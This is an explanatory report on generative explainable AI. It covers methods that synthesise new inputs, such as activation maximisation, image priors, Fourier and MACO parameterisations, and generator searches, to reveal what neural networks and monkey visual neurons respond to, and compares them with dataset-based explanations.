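# Generative explainable AI: explaining neural networks by synthesising new inputs

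## What does it mean to explain a network by making new inputs?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. These methods are especially needed for neural networks, because no programmer writes down the rules they follow. Instead, a training procedure sets a very large number of numerical weights, which together determine the network's behaviour. Generative explainable AI is a family of XAI methods that create new inputs for a trained network, such as synthetic images, and steer their creation to reveal what the network responds to. Most other XAI methods use existing inputs, for example by highlighting the part of a photograph that most influenced the network's output.

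This family of methods has no settled name. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, uses the term "synthesis-based explanations", while *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "feature synthesis". An older term, "feature visualisation", refers to pictures that make one chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still uses it in that sense.

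### A network that recognises zebras

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose the inputs are photographs and one of the classes is "zebra". Many classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a version with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

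A photograph enters the classifier as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. These numbers pass through layers of artificial neurons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) describes the simplest design, in which a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning that each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer and many neurons share one set of weights. The neurons that share weights form a channel, which acts as a single detector applied at every position in the picture. The last layer has one output per class. Its activation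 is the class score, and a final formula turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

Here, a feature is a property of the input that an activation depends on. The zebra score may depend on stripes, the obvious candidate, but also on the horse-like outline, upright mane or dry grass that photographs of zebras tend to contain. The weights have no labels to identify which of these properties raise the score. High accuracy on test photographs doesn't identify them either, because the properties usually appear together.

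### Explanations from inputs that exist

An explanation is dataset-based when its author assembles it from inputs that already exist. The best-known type is the attribution map, or saliency map, which concerns one photograph at a time. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned as follows. If the zebra score were simply a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of a given photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

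$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $w$ holds the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel value. One backward pass through the network computes all of $w$. Taking the largest magnitude among the three colour values of each pixel gives a map that is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. These maps can help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, and had a 46.4% error rate with a network that was never trained on object positions. The winning entry, which was trained on them, had a 29.9% error rate. Later methods compute importance differently. LIME and SHAP, for example, alter parts of the input many times and fit a simple model to the effects. The result is still a set of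 weights over the parts of an input that the user already had.

Top-activating examples concern a neuron or a channel instead of a photograph. The researcher runs a large collection of images through the network and keeps the ones that activate the neuron or channel most. If the best images for a channel are zebras, striped shirts and barcodes, a reader will guess that the channel detects stripes. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, compare the procedure to neuroscience experiments in which people looked at many pictures while researchers recorded from single brain cells. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her in costume and her printed name. La Rosa uses the term feature probing both for finding top-activating examples and for a refinement in which people label the images with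 concepts beforehand, so that a program can match each neuron to the label that best fits its activations.

A third method builds real examples into the classifier itself. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ProtoPNet to tell 200 species of bird apart by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype starts as a vector that the training procedure can adjust freely. At intervals, the procedure replaces it with the nearest vector from a patch of a training image of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a piece of a real photograph. The network scores each species with a weighted sum of the similarities. In one example, the best-matching patch of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's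 head. They deliberately used real patches because an earlier design by Li and colleagues had drawn its prototypes with a decoder, a network that turns internal codes back into pictures, and the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs.

The last common type of explanation starts from a human concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected small sets of images for concepts such as "striped". They found that shifting the network's activations in the direction typical of striped images raised the zebra score.

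### What changes when the input is new

In their 2013 paper, Simonyan and colleagues used the same derivative for both approaches. To make a saliency map, they computed the derivative of the class score once and displayed it. To make what they called a class model, they used the derivative to change the picture repeatedly, raising the score while keeping the network's weights fixed, which produced an artificial image. In La Rosa's terms, the saliency map is a local explanation, valid for a single prediction, and the artificial image is a global one because it concerns the whole class.

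A synthesis-based explanation uses inputs created for the purpose of explaining the network. Much of its appeal is that people can look at the result. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* argues that users probably can't make sense of a layer's activations but may understand examples of what produces them. Real examples are also easy to look at, but synthetic ones can give better evidence of which features the network responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the case of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The grass may not have contributed to the response, since it would have been in the photograph anyway. If grass appears in an image synthesised to excite that neuron, there is better reason to think that it contributes. This is not proof, because the synthesis procedure may have biases of its own.

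The contrast is easiest to state as a search problem. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of interest for an input $x$, for instance the zebra score. Let $D$ be a finite dataset and $X$ the set of all possible inputs. Someone who wants a top-activating example looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in D} a(x),$$

the member of $D$ with the highest activation. Someone who synthesises an input looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} a(x).$$

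Only the set under the "max" has changed. A computer can evaluate every member of $D$ and be certain of the best one, but $X$ is too large for that. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. The search has to move step by step from a starting point, and it may stop at an image that is merely better than its neighbours. But every image in $D$ is also in $X$, so the highest activation in $X$ is at least as high as the highest in $D$, and the search can reach combinations of features that nobody has photographed.

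Nothing in the second formula requires that the winning image look like anything. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, illustrates what happens without further constraints: the search tends to end in noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the network strongly and mean nothing to a person. One remedy is to search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator $G$ is a model that turns a code $z$, often a list of random numbers, into an image or other data, and the problem becomes

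$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} a(G(z)), \qquad x^{*} = G(z^{*}).$$

This third formula makes the difference between the two families seem like a matter of degree. *Feature Visualization* (2017) places all these searches on one spectrum, with unconstrained search at one end, choosing from a dataset at the other, and learned generators close to the dataset end. Searching a generator that had only memorised its training photographs would in effect be choosing from a dataset.

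Some methods fit the formulas badly. An attribution map involves no search for $x$, because the user supplies the photograph. Counterfactuals are versions of an input that are as close to it as possible but have a different output, and La Rosa notes that some methods generate them while others pick them from a dataset. Some methods are hybrids, such as a tool introduced by Casper and colleagues that makes a new image by pasting one natural image into another. LIME and SHAP also produce altered inputs, but only as an intermediate step, and the reader ends up seeing a weighting of the original. A workable test of whether a method explains by making new inputs is whether the input it shows the reader existed before the explanation did.

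### Generators and latent space

The set of all codes that a generator accepts is its latent space. Neighbouring codes usually give similar pictures, which makes it possible to search through them gradually. Two types of generator matter most for this subject, and *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) briefly describes both. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. One makes images from random codes, and the other tries to tell those images from real ones. The first improves by learning to make images that the second misclassifies as real. A diffusion model learns from images to which its developers have added noise, a little at a time, until only noise is left. The model learns to reverse these steps, so it can make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in stages. Text-to-image models guide this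 process with a written description, which another network encodes as a list of numbers. Many diffusion models save computation by working on compressed codes instead of pixels, and a separate decoder then produces the final image.

Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the code of a generator trained on GAN principles, following the derivative of the chosen activation back through the classifier and the generator. In *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020) instead used an evolutionary search that needs no derivatives, only the network's responses. It therefore works without access to the network's internals or training data, and they applied it to text and tables as well as images.

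*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to dataset search. It still explains a classification by prototypes, but generates them with FLUX, a text-to-image model. It first makes pictures from the class names and finds, for each channel of the classifier, the name whose pictures isolate that channel best. Then it adjusts the encoded text, leaving FLUX unchanged, until the pictures isolate the channel better. The method is meant for places like hospitals and banks, where access to the original data may be restricted. Borycki and colleagues call it data-free, and the user does not need any images. However, FLUX was trained on a great many images, and the prototypes can show only what it can draw.

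### Three similar names

"Generative" and "explain" are used together in at least three other senses. In Schneider's term GenXAI, "generative" describes the models being explained, such as chatbots and image generators, and the explanation can use any technique. GenXAI overlaps with the subject of this report when researchers synthesise inputs to explain a generative model, as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* does by extending feature visualisation to diffusion models.

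Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose Explanatory AI, in which a system such as a language model writes explanations for the people who must act on a recommendation. Their example is a system that recommends changing the dose of a medicine. A conventional explanation might list the influence of age as +0.12 and of blood pressure as −0.08, whereas a nurse wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. Meske and colleagues see their approach as a complement to XAI and are willing to prioritise plausibility in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. The language model generates an account for a human reader, but nobody feeds that account back into the network under study to see how the network responds, which is an essential step in a synthesis-based explanation.

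Generative interpretability is a property of a network's design. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, defines it as the property of exposing, during computation, intermediate checkpoints that people can read and change. A customer-service system might stop at an explicit refund amount, which a supervisor could correct before any money moves. Developers have to build these checkpoints into the network. Most methods that synthesise inputs instead explain a network after training, which Yang calls "post-hoc interpretability" and considers inadequate for systems that act in the world, because it doesn't let anyone intervene before an output takes effect. On this point, generative interpretability is a rival to most of these methods, despite the similar name.

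## What do explanations built from existing data miss?

A dataset can mislead someone using it to explain a network. It may lack a feature that the network responds to, or contain that feature only alongside others, so that nobody can tell which one matters. It may also cover only a narrow range of the possible inputs, when a different range would have suggested a different explanation. Each problem is an argument for creating new inputs, but each argument has a reply, usually that more or better data would also solve the problem.

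### Features the dataset lacks

Casper and colleagues argue that a tool that studies a network using a dataset can, in principle, only characterise how the network behaves on the features in that dataset. They give the example of trojans, which are flaws that someone implants in a network so that a trigger feature produces a specific output. Examining a dataset can't expose a trojan unless some input in it already contains the trigger.

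Ordinary rare features cause the same difficulty. Suppose a feature occurs in a share $p$ of all images, and a researcher draws $n$ images at random. The probability that none of them has the feature is

$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a feature appears in 1 of 100,000 images, the probability that a sample of 50,000 contains no example of it is about $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, so the researcher will probably miss it. But a system that processes a million such images a day would process about ten with the feature.

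By the same formula, a dataset needs about 300,000 images to have a 95% chance of including the feature at least once. One example rarely reveals a pattern, though, and a dataset needs a million images to contain ten on average. ImageNet's training set is in that range, with 1.2 million photographs, so using a bigger dataset is a reasonable way to find features this rare. But it doesn't help if the collection process excludes a feature, because $p$ is then zero and the chance of including the feature stays zero however large $n$ is. This can happen with ImageNet, because its makers gathered photographs for chosen classes rather than at random from everything a camera might see.

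In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap, this one in the vocabulary available for describing a neuron. Their method starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and uses 50 photographs per class to find the names that best fit the neuron. A language model then proposes new descriptions, a text-to-image model generates five pictures of each, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the description's score. After ten rounds and a final summary, the best description was one the language model had proposed for 25% of neurons on average. One neuron started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting".

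That 25% overstates what the photographs lack. ImageNet may well contain people lifting weights, labelled "dumbbell". Each score is also based on only five pictures, and every round adds another chance of a high score by chance alone. Even with synthesis, the method still depended on its starting data. It failed to find a feature related to graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting from class names unrelated to that feature.

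Casper and colleagues point out that, for data a user already has, looking directly at how the network handles those inputs may work as well as an interpretability tool, or better. If so, dataset-based tools add little to what the user can already learn from that data, and they can't show how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Features that occur together

A dataset may contain the right feature and still not identify it. Suppose all the photographs that most activate a neuron show dogs on grass. The neuron may respond to the snout, to the grass or to both. With invented activations, the possibilities look like this:

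| What the neuron responds to | Snout and grass | Neither | Snout without grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grass only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both equally | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If snouts and grass always appear together in the dataset, all three rules fit it perfectly. Only an image from the last column would distinguish them, and the dataset has none. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal computations of networks, attributes many of the weaknesses of top-activating examples to the fact that they offer correlational rather than causal explanations.

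According to *Feature Visualization*, optimisation separates what causes a behaviour from what only correlates with the causes. As with the grass in the lawn-mower example, anything that doesn't raise the activation should be missing from the synthesised image. The article gives examples from three neurons in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The photographs that activate these neurons most suggest baseballs, animal faces and clouds, but the article describes the features in the synthesised images as stripes, snouts and fluffiness. These examples show that a first guess from photographs can be too specific, though three chosen cases can't show how often the two kinds of evidence disagree.

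Synthesised images can mislead in the same way. For another neuron, the search produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. Real photographs that activated the neuron supported this guess, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. In this case, the dataset did contain an image that could separate the two guesses, because it showed a fur-like texture without a dog's head.

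The protection against confounding also weakens as the prior, the built-in preference for recognisable pictures, gets stronger. *Feature Visualization* warns that strong priors make images more realistic but risk misleading correlations. If nearly all of a generator's training photographs show dogs on grass, it will tend to draw grass whether or not grass excites the neuron.

In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) estimated how common confounding is in research on the human brain. They used brain scans of four people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs, and a model that predicts a person's scan for a new image. For each of 260 concepts, such as a human face or a person surfing, they generated pictures of the concept, then used an editing model to remove it from some of them while preserving the rest of the image. They also generated pictures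 of related things, such as waves and beaches for surfing. More than 70% of the regions that earlier methods would select for strong activation did not respond specifically to the concept.

This test was strict because it compared each picture with whichever edit excited the region most. Much of it also relied on predicted scans. The result is still a warning for both families of explanation. The standard method in the comparison selects regions by their response to generated pictures, and these can also be confounded, because a text-to-image model that draws a surfer will usually draw the sea as well. Comparing matched pictures, one with the concept and one without, exposed the problem.

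The best defence of existing data also relies on matched pairs. No dataset can contain every combination of features, since even twenty features that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations. But a researcher who suspects that the grass matters needs only a few photographs of dogs on carpet, and if there are none, editing can supply them. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed objects from real photographs to check their descriptions of neurons. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of the "volcano" neuron to almost nothing, and removing a steam train did the same to the "steam train" neuron. However, the editing model sometimes left the object in place or introduced artefacts, so when a test failed, they couldn't always tell whether the description was wrong or the edit was bad. Editing also goes beyond existing data, because an edited photograph is a new input even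 though it keeps most of the real scene.

Cropping keeps that restriction, because every pixel in a crop comes from a real photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues question whether cropping works, but their results are too mixed to rule it out. They compared LINE with Describe-and-Dissect, which crops the regions that excite a neuron and has other models describe the crops. One test generates pictures from each description and checks whether they excite the neuron more than control images do, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.77. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the gap to the crops, which often show uninterpretable fragments and lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". But a second test used real images and measured how closely a neuron's activation follows the match between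 image and description. On that test, Describe-and-Dissect beat LINE for both classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

### One neuron, several meanings

Different datasets can also suggest different meanings for the same neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A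 researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether a group was random or contained top-activating sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons and in 14% of the random groups. Across four collections, including a second sample from Wikipedia, neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, so neuron 221 was not unusual. But when the researchers ranked sentences by arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers instead of by a single neuron, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the groups. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything in particular.

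Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the collections. The collections differ so much that a simple classifier can tell which one a sentence came from using the 768 numbers BERT gives it. They also note that BERT gives similar numbers to similar sentences, so the sentences that score highest on any one measure tend to come from the same cluster and resemble each other whatever the measure represents. Some annotators were also much quicker to see patterns than others.

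Some patterns were real. Within the Quora questions, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27.8% of word-neuron pairs. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets rather than synthesising sentences. Choosing the data well can also help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example involving sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split a larger network's activations into features. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. The survey nevertheless describes this dependence on data as undesirable in a method that researchers hoped would find a network's basic units of computation.

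New inputs can also serve as the additional dataset. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons, converts a written hypothesis about a neuron into prompts for a text-to-image model. If the hypothesis is right, the resulting pictures should rank among those that excite the neuron most. Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. The text-to-image model can't draw these angles on request, so for these cells the procedure also rotates each picture through a full circle.

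### Images evolved for monkey neurons

Neuroscientists also have a severe coverage problem, because they can show an animal only a tiny fraction of the possible images. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) steered an image generator using the firing of cells in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Nobody can compute derivatives through a living brain, so they used a genetic algorithm. Each experiment started with 40 random grey textures, and the monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second. The algorithm kept the generator codes for the ten images that caused the most firing and made 30 new codes by mixing and mutating the old ones. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

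Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys. In 24 of them, the strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one. The reverse was true in one, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The sets of natural images were also small, with 108 or 2,550 pictures for the cells that the paper illustrates, so a larger set might have contained images that produced stronger responses.

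Using an artificial network, the image classifier CaffeNet, allowed Ponce and colleagues to make a much larger comparison. They evolved images for its neurons, and most of these images produced higher activations than any of over 1.4 million photographs, including CaffeNet's training set. For the "honeycomb" output, the evolved image produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph. Even a dataset this large evidently doesn't contain the inputs that activate a network most.

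In one of the few experiments where natural images excited the cell more than the evolved image did, the cell responded most to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown. The difference was 3.7% of the cell's maximum firing rate. The evolved image somewhat resembled that worker. Ponce and colleagues argue that it was still useful because it showed which features of the photographs had excited the cell, without the incidental details.

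The amount of incidental detail in an evolved image depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran pairs of searches for the same cells. One search used the earlier type of generator, which tends to produce textures, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. At one recording site, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass. Both images caused about the same amount of firing, and the bird's neck had a curved edge like the one in the first image. Someone who saw only the bird image would again not know whether the grass mattered.

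Generators have gaps in coverage too. For cells in the primary visual cortex, all ten searches with the texture generator significantly increased firing, but none of the ten with BigGAN did. Choosing a generator carries some of the same risk as choosing a text collection for BERT, so it is sensible to try more than one in both cases.

### Inputs that never occur

A synthesised image that excites a neuron more than any photograph may not matter if nothing like it will ever reach the network. *Feature Visualization* concedes that images made with weak priors are less connected to real use. It also says that datasets show a whole range of activations, from weak to strong, while a search usually gives one extreme. Ponce and colleagues suggest that their evolved images may lie outside what the animal would normally encounter.

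This objection has force, but inputs missing from the dataset can still occur in use. The feature that was probably missing from a sample of 50,000 images still turned up ten times a day. Casper and colleagues also point to adversaries, who may choose an input because the network mishandles it, however unlikely that input would otherwise be. The objection is therefore stronger for a camera fixed above a production line than for a service where anyone can upload a picture.

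An evolved image that looks like no real object can also help to predict which photographs will excite a cell. Ponce and colleagues tested this in three monkeys. They used a classifier's internal activations to find the ten photographs most similar to a cell's evolved image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least similar. The cells responded most strongly to the most similar photographs, although less strongly than to the evolved images themselves. It remains unknown whether the photograph that most excited a cell would have predicted its responses equally well.

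## How is an input synthesised, and why does it need a prior?

Activation maximisation is the basic method for synthesising inputs. It is a search for the input that makes a chosen activation as large as possible. A computer starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network and records the activation. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, the list of derivatives of the activation with respect to every pixel value. The sign of each derivative shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the activation, and its size shows how strongly. The computer changes all the pixel values a little in the helpful direction, then repeats the procedure with the new image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one round as

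$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The user chooses the step size and the number of rounds. Training a network relies on the same kind of calculation, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone.

### From 2009 to DeepDream

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits the method to a Université de Montréal technical report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). In it, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used the method on the hidden layers of deep belief networks, an early type of deep network that learned without labels. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. The images from these searches were hard to recognise, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015)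 introduced several new constraints to make them clearer.

The method reached the general public in June 2015, when three Google employees, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), published dreamlike pictures in the blog post *Inceptionism*. Their technique, soon known as DeepDream, can start from a photograph instead of noise and strengthen whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. Two weeks later they released the code with *DeepDream* (2015), which shows a rocky landscape before and after a network trained on pictures of places transformed it. They intended the technique as a tool for finding out what each layer had learned, but noted that it also produced art.

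### Why the search ends in noise

A very simple network explains why early researchers had so much trouble getting recognisable images. Suppose it consists of one unit that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. The image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient is then just the list of weights. Changing every number by 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the activation by

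$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 15.$$

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, nobody would see a change of 0.01.

For comparison, suppose the signs of the weights are random and a photograph's pixel values typically lie about 0.25 from mid-grey. Most of the products then cancel, and the photograph moves the activation by only about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times 0.25 \approx 1$ from its value for a plain grey image. The invisible change adds 15, which is about fifteen times the effect of everything visible in the photograph. Larger images make the imbalance worse. With four times as many pixels, the invisible change would add 60, but the typical effect of a photograph would only double.

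This effective change is a speckle that follows the signs of the weights, so a person sees only noise. The search in a real network can build up the same kind of speckle, because the search moves in small steps and the network behaves almost like a weighted sum within each step.

Starting the same search from a photograph can produce an adversarial example, an input with changes that people barely notice but that alter the network's output. Starting from noise can produce an image that nobody can recognise but that the network assigns to a class with high confidence. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) calls this a "fooling" example. In both cases the search has worked, because the network does respond strongly to the result, but a person looking at the image learns little about how the network handles ordinary pictures.

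The noise also depends on the network. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note that it is less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They also synthesised ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that divides an image into patches. Even with the then-standard constraints, these images had far more fine, rapidly alternating detail than natural photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

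### The prior as a probability

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

$R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the activation. The penalty is one form of prior.

The name comes from probability theory, and *Plug & Play Generative Networks* explains the connection. Suppose the aim is to find a likely image given that it belongs to class $y$. Bayes' rule gives

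$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y).$$

The last term is the same for every image, so the search can ignore it. The classifier gives $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the class given the image. The prior $p(x)$ is the probability of the image regardless of its class. In the search objective, $a(x)$ corresponds to $\log p(y \mid x)$ and $-\lambda R(x)$ to $\log p(x)$. Searching without a penalty therefore amounts to giving every possible image the same prior probability, even though almost all possible images are noise.

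For class outputs, the correspondence is not exact. A classifier turns its scores $a_k$ into probabilities with

$$\log p(y \mid x) = a_y(x) - \log \sum_k e^{a_k(x)},$$

so a search can also raise the probability of a class by lowering the scores of its rivals. This can affect the result. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised scores, the images for "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" were almost indistinguishable. In preliminary tests, maximising the probabilities gave patterns that differed between the two.

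The probabilistic version also gives a more general rule for each round:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 u + \epsilon_2 v + \epsilon_3 \xi .$$

Here $u$ is the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which points towards pictures in general, and $v$ is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$, which points towards the chosen class. The last term, $\xi$, is random noise, which helps the search reach different images on different runs. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero gives the unconstrained search. A simple early prior shrinks every pixel value slightly towards grey in each round, which amounts to assuming that pixel values follow independent bell curves. This limits contrast but gives speckle the same probability as a face with the same contrast.

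### Smoothness and random shifts

Total variation can distinguish them. This penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixel values, so it is small for smooth pictures and large for speckles. In the simple network example, the image has about 300,000 pairs of neighbouring values, and in the speckle they differ by 0.01 on average. The penalty is therefore about 3,000, compared with a gain of 15. If $\lambda$ is more than about 0.005, the penalty multiplied by $\lambda$ is larger than the gain.

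But edges are also abrupt changes, so the penalty discourages real outlines along with the noise. Blurring the image after every round has the same drawback. Fel and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to use a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The other is to smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still build up if it recurs in the gradient round after round.

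Random transformations also reduce noise. Before each round, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, so the search must find an image that activates the network on average across these versions. Shifting the speckle by a single pixel breaks its match with the weights, and its effect falls from 15 to about 0.04. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after such a shift. Mordvintsev and colleagues used this method in 2015, and it became standard. Fel and colleagues report that the method in *Feature Visualization* needed a dozen transformations for VGG and fails on modern networks however many it uses.

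### Waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* also changed the search so that it adjusts the waves that make up an image. A calculation called the Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of these waves. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). This method, called the Fourier parameterisation, multiplies each wave by a fixed factor that is larger for low frequencies.

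This makes broad shapes grow faster than fine detail. If one wave's factor is twice another's, the same gradient changes that wave four times as much, because the program applies the factor once when computing the gradient and again when rebuilding the image. The factors affect the path the search takes but don't rule out any image. That may explain why the method fails on deep networks, where, according to Fel and colleagues, high frequencies eventually appear in the image anyway.

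Their own method, MACO, makes the preference into a strict rule. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at the average for ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\,e^{i\varphi}\bigr), \qquad r \text{ fixed}, \quad \varphi \text{ adjustable}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, $r$ holds the magnitudes and $\varphi$ holds the phases. The choice is based on psychological experiments which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The rule halves the number of values to adjust and needs no $\lambda$. The program still crops the image at random and adds a little random noise, and it runs for 256 rounds.

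Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 classes. They first tested whether other classifiers would recognise the intended class, a test that an image should fail if it works only because of one network's quirks. For images made from the vision transformer FlexiViT, six other classifiers recognised the class in 64% to 96% of MACO's images and 25% to 61% of those made with the ordinary Fourier method. In a second test, 174 people predicted which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a class output more. People who had seen MACO's images for that output did significantly better than those who had seen ordinary Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

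The constraints that make images recognisable also have drawbacks. When Fel and colleagues removed both MACO's random transformations and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became much less like natural photographs. They also note that requiring natural magnitudes could hide a feature whose image would need an unnatural spectrum. The rule also forces every image to contain an average amount of fine detail, even if the best image for a neuron is a clear sky. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which strengthens a feature in a real photograph instead of starting from noise, tested MACO with that photograph's magnitudes. The results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than with the ordinary Fourier method, and the paper suggests that MACO is too constrained for this purpose.

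### Searching a generator's codes

Unlike these priors, which are general rules about images, a generator contains information about what dogs or bridges look like. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that could rebuild photographs from the activations in one layer of the classifier CaffeNet, so the code for an image was a list of 4,096 activations. Their search included a small penalty on large values in the code. It also kept each activation within a range typical of real photographs, which improved the images considerably.

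Codes from early layers gave repeated fragments, probably because each number in such a code describes only a small patch and nothing coordinates the patches, whereas codes from a later layer, where each number depends on the whole image, gave coherent objects. The generator also worked for a scene classifier, although it was trained only on ImageNet photographs. Image quality fell when the design of the network under study differed greatly from CaffeNet's.

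When Nguyen and colleagues synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities, the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. This suggested that the network ignores the order of frames, and shuffling the frames of a real video left its decision largely unchanged. They also synthesised images for a "swimming trunks" output at different stages of training. The early images showed people against a blue ocean, and the trunks appeared only after about 300,000 training steps.

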